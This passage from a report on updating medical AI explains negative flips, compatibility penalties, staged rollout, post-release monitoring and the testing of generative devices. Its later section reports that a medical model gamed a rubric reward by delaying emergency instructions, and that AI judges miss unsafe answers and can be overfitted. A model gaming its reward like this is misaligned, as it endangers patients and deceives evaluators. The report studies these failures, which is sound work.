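The choice between such methods can affect some groups more than others. Ceccon and colleagues trained models in five stages to recognize new chest diseases. The two most accurate methods were learning without forgetting and a variant that uses the old version's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. The variant was less biased between groups of patients, but a maker who compared only average accuracy would have missed this difference.

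### Penalising departures from right answers

Replay protects old kinds of patient, but ordinary retraining can still change right answers at random. To discourage this, the maker can add a penalty to the error that training tries to minimise. Yan and colleagues used this one:

Penalty = Σ (1 + 5 × 1(old version right)) × difference between old and new scores

Training penalizes the new version slightly for departing from any of the old version's answers and six times as much for departing from a right one. When a network of the same design was retrained, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Raising the extra weight on right answers from 5 to 20 produced more flips and a higher error rate than using no penalty. When the update added new categories, the penalty reduced flips only from 8.1% to between 7.1% and 7.4%.

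Ötles and colleagues designed a penalty for medical models that rank patients by risk. It is based on Cᴿ, the share of correctly ranked pairs that survive an update. Training adjusts a model in small steps, so it needs a measure that changes smoothly, but a pair is either in the right order or not. They therefore replaced each yes-or-no count with a smooth curve:

σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × d))

Smooth Cᴿ = Σ σ(oⱼ − oᵢ) × σ(uⱼ − uᵢ) ÷ Σ σ(oⱼ − oᵢ)

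Loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (1 − smooth Cᴿ)

As before, o and u are the old and updated scores, and patient j has the condition while patient i does not. The curve is close to 1 when j's score is well above i's and close to 0 when it is well below, and s sets how sharply the curve rises in between. The maker chooses α. When α is 1, training ignores compatibility, and lower values give compatibility more weight.

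They compared this with the best of 150 ordinary updates to their intensive-care model. With α at 0.5, and equal weight on AUROC and compatibility when choosing the final model, Cᴿ rose from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035). The share of correctly ranked pairs that the update reversed fell by about a third, from 5.3% to 3.4%.

The AUROC fell by 0.009, which was not statistically significant, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the test does not rule out a loss that would matter to patients. Of the 121 combinations of settings tested, 57 improved compatibility significantly without a significant fall in AUROC.

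The penalty weights all pairs equally, so most of the protection goes to the largest group. A maker could give more weight to pairs that include group B patients, but would have to test whether that helps.

### Averaging several models

Much of the disagreement between two versions comes from chance in training, and averaging the scores of several models reduces it. Yan and colleagues trained 16 networks for the old version and 16 for the new, and averaged the scores within each set. Negative flips fell to 1.7%, and both versions became more accurate. But a hospital using this method would have to run 16 models on every image.

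Two methods keep most of the benefit of combining several models but require running only one. Schumann and colleagues averaged the internal numbers of several new models into one, which reduced negative flips as much as averaging the models' answers did. *ELODI* (2022) instead trains one model to imitate the whole set. Neither study used medical data.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, so if every retrained copy does worse on the older scanner, their average will too. Wu and colleagues averaged five models at every stage of the pneumothorax experiment, and performance at the old hospitals still fell by 0.176.

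### Keeping the old version for the group that loses

When the new version cannot be made safe for group B, the maker can leave that group on the old one. In the 1,000-patient example, this gives 888 right answers instead of 880. It removes the 12 negative flips in group B and leaves the 18 in group A.

This depends on using the right version for each patient. That is easy when patients are grouped by scanner, because an image file normally records the machine. It is harder when the software has to infer the group. In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) added a small separate module to a chest X-ray model for each new dataset and froze the earlier modules. Forgetting lowered AUROC by only 0.012, but the software chose the right module for only 75% of X-rays.

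With routing that poor, the 1,000-patient example would go wrong. If a share r of each group goes to the right version, and misrouted patients are typical of their group, the expected number of right answers is:

Right answers = 842 + 46 × r

If the routing is right 75% of the time, the total is about 877, which is worse than giving everyone the new version. Using two versions is better only if the routing is right more than 83% of the time.

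Routing by race or sex is legally much riskier than routing by scanner. It makes a protected characteristic an input, so the duties in US discrimination law described in the previous section apply to the tool. The hospital would also be treating patients differently on purpose, which it might struggle to defend even if each group got the version that worked better for it. The race multiplier in the old kidney formula was a group-specific model, and US specialists recommended abandoning it.

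The practical problems grow with time. The maker has to keep fixing, testing and monitoring a version it would rather retire, and that version's performance will drift like any other's. Someone also has to decide what happens when a group B hospital buys a new scanner, or when the same patient has scans from both machines.

### A separate version for each hospital

Wu and colleagues would go further and let makers retrain and validate a model for each site under a single authorisation. Their results support this. After fine-tuning on 5,000 local cases, five of the six models came within about 0.03 of the AUROC of a model trained at that hospital from the start. The old hospital would lose nothing because it would keep its own version.

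PERISCOPE, a system that predicts infections after surgery, already works this way. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues built it at one Dutch hospital and retrained it separately at another Dutch hospital and a Belgian one (*Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, 2024). Predictions improved significantly at both, and the three final versions had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91 for infections within 30 days. But the study required more than 10,000 operations at each hospital for training and more than 2,000 for testing, which many small hospitals could not supply. The researchers also had no data on race or income, so they could not check whether predictions got worse for any racial or income group.

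A regulator cannot realistically review hundreds of local models individually. It would have to authorise the retraining method and the test that each local version must pass, and rely on records of which hospital runs which version. The hard part would be testing enough patients at each hospital. In the earlier example, testing group B with a 5-point margin took about 500 of its patients, so 100 hospitals with their own versions would need about 50,000. If the regulator let hospitals pool their results, a bad version at one of them could go unnoticed in the average.

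### Withholding doubtful answers

The last remedy is abstention, in which the software gives no answer in doubtful cases and leaves them to a doctor. One simple rule is to run both versions and abstain whenever they disagree. In the 1,000-patient example, 90 patients would get no answer, and 820 of the other 910 answers (90%) would be right. No patient would get a wrong answer in place of a right one. But the software would abstain for 16% of group B, the group that the update harmed, and only 8% of group A.

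Bilionis and colleagues found a similar pattern among young people with diabetes. Their software withheld a prediction when a patient's week looked too unlike the weeks in the training data. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate. However, 8.4% of patients in lower-income families had no prediction for more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% in higher-income families. The difference was similar for caregivers' education. If half of the 496 participants were in each income group, these figures would be about 21 people and 13 people, so the gap could be partly chance. The result for sex is unclear, because abstention is higher among boys in the paper's text but higher among girls in its table.

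Abstaining when a model is unsure also misses some of the errors that an update introduces, known as negative flips. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to be uncertain cases, but that uncertainty does not clearly separate them from other cases. According to *ELODI*, the new version makes some of these errors with high confidence.

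## Releasing the update and watching for harm

An update that has passed its tests can still cause harm in use. Live data may arrive late or in a different format from the stored cases, and doctors may respond to the new version in ways that stored cases cannot reveal. A careful maker therefore introduces the new version into patients' care gradually and keeps the old one ready in case hospitals need it back.

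### From a silent run to full release

The first step is a silent run, in which the new version runs on every new patient's data but staff see only the old version's answers. According to *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict infections after surgery, a silent run can show whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would get and how accurate the predictions are for incoming patients. The maker can also measure how often the two versions disagree without waiting for patients' outcomes.

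A silent run cannot show how doctors will use the new answers, so the maker has to release the update at some hospitals to find out. If the first hospitals all have newer scanners, this stage will reveal nothing about group B. The maker can also choose at random which hospitals get the update first, so that those still on the old version provide a fair comparison.

A schedule for the model in the 1,000-patient example might look like this, though the periods and limits are only illustrative:

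| Stage | Who acts on the new answers | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run for one month at ten hospitals, three of them with the older scanner | Nobody | For each scanner, the share of patients flagged is within 2 points of the share in the tests |
| Release for three months at four of these hospitals, two of them with the older scanner | Doctors at four hospitals | Experts review the cases where the versions disagree and find no more new errors than the plan allows for either scanner |
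| Release for six months at half of all hospitals, chosen by lot | Doctors at half the hospitals | These hospitals miss no larger a share of cancers than the others |
| Full release | All doctors | None, but the old version runs silently for another year |

This would take ten months, during which group A's patients at most hospitals would wait for a better version. The authorised plan would also have to allow two versions at once, which the specimen plan in the PCCP section does not allow.

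The maker should set the triggers for a rollback before release, because afterwards it has a commercial reason to explain bad results away. Running the old version silently after the switch confirms that it still works with the hospital's current systems and can help identify the cause of a decline. If both versions get worse at once, the cause is probably a change in the patients or equipment, and a rollback would not help. Rotalinti and colleagues advise considering a decline's cause, speed, size and effect on patients before choosing a response.

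### Two versions of a calcium-scoring tool

A hospital can also run both versions of an image-reading model on its own stored scans. In *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*, Carey describes how a team at a medical centre in Cleveland compared versions 1.3 and 1.4 of an FDA-cleared tool on 110 chest CT scans. The tool measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, and checks for stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open.

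The update found 8 of the 10 known stents, whereas the old version had found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one (scores of 1 to 99), and one moved there from severe. A score of 100 or more is a common reason to recommend a statin, so some of these patients might have gone without treatment because of the update.

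The radiologists' preferences and the statistical results favored the old version in 58.2% of cases. This does not prove that the old version was more accurate, since a preference is not a reference standard and some of the lower scores may have been correct. Still, a check of only 110 scans was enough to show that an update that improved stent detection had also changed the tool's main measurement.

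### Why a better model can lead to worse decisions

An update can make doctors' knowledge of a model out of date. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists whose hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, and disagreement then fell sharply. This suggests that doctors' reliance on a model develops over a long period, though the study does not establish that they were right to agree more often.

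In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used an online game to test how an update affects people who have learned when to trust a model. Players judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could instead have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

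Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, it kept making errors on the same kind of object. For a second group, it made errors on only some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For a third, it began to make errors on objects it used to get right. The second group did better than players whose Marvin never changed, but the third did worse, despite Marvin's higher accuracy.

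The payments show how large the effect could be. A player who knows exactly which fifth of the objects Marvin gets wrong earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update corrects all those errors but introduces new ones on a different 15% of objects. If the player doesn't change strategy, then for every 100 objects:

Earnings = 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

That is 0.2 cents per object, a sixteenth of what the player earned before. After learning the new pattern, the player would earn 3.4 cents per object.

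Unlike these players, doctors can examine the patient or the scan themselves, so they may catch errors that the players could not. But doctors would take far longer to learn the new version's weaknesses, because the players learned the result of every decision immediately, whereas a doctor may not hear about a missed cancer for years.

People may not notice that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match portraits from the American Civil War with the help of face-recognition software, which switched at random between an old model and a much better one. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since their last search 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They found 63% of the matches available in the new model's results and 56% of those in the old one's, but the matches they chose with the new model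 were no more likely to be right.

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users that a new model was available without saying how it differed. Seven preferred the new model, but the users developed conflicting theories about how the two models worked. One thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time. A notice that only announces a new version could likewise leave doctors guessing how it differs.

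Makers also cannot count on users to become more cautious when an update makes a model worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update reduced its performance.

### What a change notice should contain

In 2025 the philosopher Joshua Hatherley named a related problem "update opacity." It occurs when expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model answers the same input differently from the previous version. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The maker may have kept no usable record of the change, the doctor may not be able to get the record in time, or the record may be too technical to help.

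Telling doctors about every change would not solve the problem, because they would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose a threshold for updates that remain within what the regulator has authorised:

Announce the update if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

Here m₀ is a list of measurements taken when the system was first released, mᵢ is the same list after update *i*, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute changes in the measurements.

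The result depends on what the maker measures. In the 1,000-patient example, the distance is 3 points if the maker measures only overall accuracy, and 4.2 + 8 = 12.2 points if it measures the accuracy of each group. With a threshold of 5 points, the maker would announce the update only in the second case.

Another weakness is that the rule always compares an update with the first release. Once a model behaves very differently from that release, even a trivial update requires a notice. An update that returned the model to its original behaviour would need none, although it would surprise doctors who had adapted to the changes. The maker could avoid both problems by comparing each update with the last version it announced.

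Ferrario and Hatherley use an imaginary system to illustrate what a notice should contain. The system advises whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After an update, its average performance improves slightly, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors treating a stroke have no time to read a technical document, so a short banner in the software shows the date of the update and a warning that recommendations may differ for patients over 75. With one click, doctors can see which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. The hospital's safety staff get a longer summary that includes the reason for the update, and auditors get the full record.

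For the 1,000-patient example, a banner might read: "AI updated 5 December. Newer scanners: 89% of answers right (was 85%). Older scanner: 77% right (was 85%)." A doctor with only the older scanner could fairly ask why the hospital installed the update. A notice helps doctors adjust to a change, but it does not make group B's loss acceptable.

The maker would also record that the hospital had received and acknowledged the notice. In the stroke example, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update wrongly keeps a patient under observation, and neither the maker nor the hospital can show that anyone had told the doctor. A record would show who had been told, but it could also unfairly shift blame to a doctor who dismissed a banner about the update during an emergency.

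### Epic's revised sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but several independent studies found that it performed poorly. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. Across the four systems, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those the old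 version flagged.

Two other evaluations ran the new version silently: *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

| | Wong and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
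| Hospital visits | 227,091 | 31,951 | 198,494 |
| Retrained on local patients | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUROC, one score per visit | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AUROC, every prediction | 0.75–0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) | 0.62 (within 8 hours) | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most studies use only one score per visit, typically the highest, which makes the model look better than it does to staff who receive repeated alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted visits, but 24 when they counted predictions.

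Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital should therefore test an update with the muting rule it intends to use.

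The measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions. The 0.89 fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, since ordering one often means that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

None of this shows which patients lost a correct warning in the update. Wong and colleagues checked the new version's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major unexplained differences, but they did not report how each group's results changed from the old version. For both versions, their comparison also excluded patients who had no blood count and developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The update might be worse for them because the new version, unlike the old one, gives no reliable score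 in that hour without a blood count.

In August 2025, almost three years after the new version's release, 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the old one. Letting hospitals decline an update protects them from a bad one, but it can also leave patients with a worse model for years.

### When outcomes are late or scarce

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its answers with what happens to patients. But as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out, outcomes after release are often late, expensive to establish or missing. The paper recommends formal statistical tests for changes in the model's performance, which require outcome data, and for changes in the patients, which can be detected without it.

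A hospital can also track the model's answers, for instance by checking whether it flags more patients than last month. Guan and colleagues describe several such methods. They can detect a change within days, but they cannot distinguish a rise in disease from a rise in false alarms. They can also miss harm, because the total stays the same if the model stops flagging one group of patients and starts flagging equally many others.

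Harm to small groups is even harder to detect. Suppose an update lowers sensitivity for group B from 85% to 77%. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 140 group B patients with cancer to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 1 scan in 100 shows cancer and a tenth of scans come from group B, the hospitals would have to follow about 140,000 scans. Few hospitals could do that alone, so someone has to combine their results while still analyzing each group separately.

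### When treatment hides the right answer

A model that predicts a preventable event can look wrong when doctors act on its prediction and prevent the event. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents 20 of the 40 events.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
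|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. Retraining on these records would make matters worse, because the new version would underestimate the risk to patients like those 40.

This also biases a silent run in favour of the new version. If only the old version flags a patient, treatment may prevent the event and make the warning look false. If only the new version flags a patient, nobody acts on the warning, so the event still happens and the warning counts as correct.

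The bias can go the other way with sepsis. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the hospital compares patients with similar predicted risks. In addition, either the records must contain everything that influenced the choice of treatment, or any bias in that choice must stay constant. An update can easily change that bias by changing how much doctors trust the model. If they come to treat almost everyone it flags, few untreated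 high-risk patients remain, and a decline takes longer to detect.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes using causal inference, a set of statistical methods that can estimate what would have happened without treatment. These estimates depend on good records of why doctors treated some patients and not others.

Experiments rely less on such assumptions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes monitoring with ordinary records from monitoring with data from a deliberate intervention. For example, a hospital could withhold the alert for a few randomly chosen patients. This would give much cleaner evidence but would be hard to defend if the hospital believed the alert saved lives.

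Changes to the alert threshold can provide a natural experiment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% risk, who might get treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing similar patients on either side of a threshold shows whether acting on the model's alerts helps them. The method fails if staff can alter the inputs to trigger or avoid an alert.

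Researchers can also reuse an earlier trial by running the new version on its patients' data. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses this approach to calculate a range for an update's effect without a new trial. It assumes that correct predictions never cause harm, which is doubtful in cancer screening because correctly finding a tumour that would never have caused symptoms can lead to needless surgery.

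### Who must report harm

Reporting rules in the United States and the European Union focus on individual incidents and on the maker:

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US maker, to the FDA | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
| US hospital | A death, to the FDA and the maker; a serious injury, to the maker | 10 working days |
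| US maker, to the FDA | A correction or removal that reduces a risk to health | 10 working days |
| EU maker, to national authorities | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| EU maker, to national authorities | A significant rise in less serious incidents | No fixed number of days |

A rollback to protect patients could count as a correction, so a US maker may have to report it even if nobody has been injured yet.

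These rules work better for a broken device than for a slightly less accurate one. Doctors expect some errors from a model that is right 85% of the time, and may see no reason to report one more. The EU duty to report trends comes closer to what group B needs, but it still depends on someone recognising the incidents and noticing what the patients have in common. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor high-risk AI systems according to the maker's instructions.

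Updates have long been a common cause of software recalls. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them (79%), the defect came from a change made after the product first went on sale.

In a more recent case, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its insulin pump in 2024, after 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could stop the insulin. This was an ordinary programming fault that users could notice when the pump shut down, but there is no such signal when a retrained model misses a cancer.

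On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered what to measure, where to get the data, what should trigger a closer look and how users' behaviour affects results. The request created no new duties.

### Whether hospitals can check each version

Many hospitals do not monitor their AI. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored theirs in 2024, and most of those did not continuously check for drift. Makers often provide little help. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-authorised healthcare AI tools had plans for monitoring after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that monitoring is rarely funded and even more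 rarely required.

The workload grows with every update. A hospital with 50 AI tools, each updated twice a year, would have 100 new versions to check. At two days each, the checks would take 200 working days a year, nearly a full-time job, not including patient follow-up.

Makers or a shared registry could do much of this work by pooling results, but hospitals have to do some checks themselves. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score at which Epic's new model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

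## Medical devices built on generative models

The tests described so far suit models that give a score or a yes-or-no answer. A generative model produces new text or images. Most devices that makers now propose use a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text and writes its answer piece by piece. Such a device might advise patients about their symptoms, or draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. An update can improve most of its answers and make some worse, as with a model that reads scans, but the worse answers are harder to find.

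Few if any of these devices are on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says the FDA does not appear to have authorised one, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. The closest example is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol determines what happens next, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). An updated language model could still do harm, for instance by misinterpreting what a patient said, but it could not change the protocol.

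There is no sign that UpDoc's clearance included a PCCP, so probably no generative device has an authorised plan for updates. (Public records can miss a plan, as they did for the Dreem headband.)

### Why free text is harder to test

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Even if the maker switches this randomness off, a patient who words the question differently may get different advice.

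Because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time, asking each version each question only once is misleading. Suppose a version gives a dangerous answer to some question 8% of the time. If a tester runs that version twice, there is about a 7% chance (92% × 8%) that the first answer is safe and the second dangerous. The tester would then record a negative flip even though the version had not changed.

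A medical question may have several right answers. Two good doctors can word their advice differently or recommend different treatments that are both reasonable. Testers therefore can't compare an answer with a single correct one, and clinicians have to read each answer and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe.

Patients can ask a chatbot anything, whereas a model that reads mammograms receives only mammograms. The chatbot's reply may also depend on what the patient said earlier in the conversation. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA accepts that tests for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit devices built on generative models.

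### Defining a negative flip by failure rates

A tester can get round the randomness by comparing rates instead of single answers. The tester asks both versions each question many times. Clinicians then score the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, without knowing which version wrote which answer. Question *q* is a negative flip if:

F_new(q) − F_old(q) > m

Here F is the share of runs in which a version gives an unacceptable answer, and m is a margin the maker sets in advance. For a model that always gives the same answer, F is either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the ordinary definition of a negative flip.

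The table applies this to four invented questions with a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Question about | Dangerous answers, old version | Dangerous answers, new version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 2% | 8% | Negative flip |
| A child's dose of painkiller | 10% | 3% | Positive flip |
| Taking two drugs together | 9% | 4% | Positive flip |
| A new rash | 7% | 5% | Neither |
| Average | 7% | 5% | |

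The new version is safer on average, but it gives four times as many dangerous answers about chest pain as the old one. Most of that harm would fall on people with heart disease, so the update would also leave a subgroup of patients worse off.

### One dangerous answer in 50, then four

The maker can only estimate the true rates. Suppose it asks each version the chest-pain question 50 times and counts as dangerous any answer that tells someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning.

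| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Measured rate | 2% | 8% |
| Plausible range for the true rate (95%) | 0.1% to 10.6% | 2.2% to 19.2% |

This does not prove that the update made the answers worse. If the two versions were equally risky, at least four of the five dangerous answers in the 100 runs would still come from the new version 18% of the time by chance. The true change in the rate of dangerous answers could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

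The result does not show that the update is safe. The update would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, because a 17-point rise in the rate of dangerous advice is still plausible. If 10,000 patients asked the question, a rise from 2% to 8% would increase the number who got dangerous advice from 200 to 800.

The maker needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 8%. But extra runs only make the estimate for this one question more precise. Running one question 50 times doesn't test the new version on 50 patients, or show how it handles a stroke.

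The maker has to divide its effort between asking more questions and repeating each one more times. One sensible approach is to ask many questions a few times each, then check any with suspicious answers using fresh runs.

Disagreement between reviewers adds uncertainty. If they decided that one of the four dangerous answers was acceptable, the comparison would become 1 against 3. Such disputes are common. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), who cite this audit in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, advise separating criteria that have a right answer, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction, from those on which clinicians can reasonably differ.

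### Using one model to judge another

Running 300 questions 50 times on each of two versions produces 30,000 answers. A clinician who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours to read them all. Developers therefore often use an AI judge, another model that scores the answers against the rubric.

AI judges seem to be weakest at noticing what is missing, such as advice to call an ambulance in an answer about chest pain. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of eight judge designs on doctors' notes. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but barely beat chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not solve this, and requiring them to look for each fact from the conversation in turn only partly helped.

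In an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, judges agreed with doctors on a graded safety scale. But when the judges had to give a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. If a judge that passes 90% of dangerous answers scored the 100 chest-pain runs, there is a 59% chance that it would miss all five dangerous answers. In that case, both versions would appear to the maker to have perfect records.

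A judge's overall agreement with clinicians can hide the unsafe answers it misses. If 5 notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe ones. Makers should therefore report how many unsafe answers the judge missed.

The judge's findings also depend on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A maker that adjusted the judge between testing the old and new versions could create or erase a large apparent difference between them. The same can happen by accident if the judge's developer updates it.

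Adding more AI judges may not help much. In the study of children's care, panels of different models agreed with doctors no more than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the doctors. Validation is often limited as well. Of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judges, and the others used a median of three experts.

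These results come from different tasks and judges, so they do not give a general error rate. They suggest a limited role for the judge, checking answers for added or altered facts, while clinicians read a random sample of the answers it passed.

### When the judge chooses the update

Errors that a judge misses do more harm if the maker also uses the judge's scores to decide which version to release. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of software that writes up a consultation and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no item for such instructions, the note passes. The maker then keeps whichever version scores best, so such omissions may persist or become more common.

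Many updates to these devices change only the prompt, the standing instructions that the maker gives the model. A maker that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest is fitting the device to the judge, even without retraining the model. Testing on fresh cases would expose an improvement due to luck, but not one due to the judge's blind spot, because the same judge would miss the same errors again.

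In one study, researchers trained a medical model with a reward that added up points for each item in a rubric. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training, judged by criteria from doctors that the researchers had kept out of training.

In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family. The prompt also lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

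Abou Mrad and colleagues propose comparing the update directly with the version it would replace, on sealed cases not used in development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the update, and should not know which version they are reading or how the judge scored it. For an update under a PCCP, the maker would record this comparison under the modification protocol. One of them co-founded a company that develops tools for accountable clinical AI, but their advice is close to what the FDA already recommends for other AI devices. The comparison would also cost far less than a clinical trial.

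### When the supplier changes the model

Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and runs on its own computers. That company can then change the device by altering the model without renaming it, or by retiring the version the device depends on.

A device maker that does not know about a change to the model cannot test it before it reaches patients. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the maker cannot roll back to it or run new tests comparing the two versions. It would have only the answers it had saved from the old version.

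Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. That should detect a broad change quickly, but not a rare danger. At 50 runs a night, the chest-pain question would take four nights to reach 200 runs. Alternatively, a maker can run a model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, but must then maintain it.

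Supplier changes are also hard to cover in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which should describe specific changes. A device maker cannot describe a switch to the supplier's next model, because that model may not exist yet. The plan could still set strict tests for the new model, but it would have to rely on them almost entirely.

### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

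The FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low for seriousness, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high.

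An update could move a device along the first axis without changing its intended use. For example, if a device used to list possible causes of chest pain and now gives patients instructions, it has become more directive, even if the maker only meant to make it clearer.

Before authorisation, the FDA might assess such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, by testing their competence on a sample of tasks. The first stage would be benchmarking, or testing outside patient care. Its ten elements include several that matter for updates:

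- repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations
- results for different groups, including people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy
- errors in both directions, since sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

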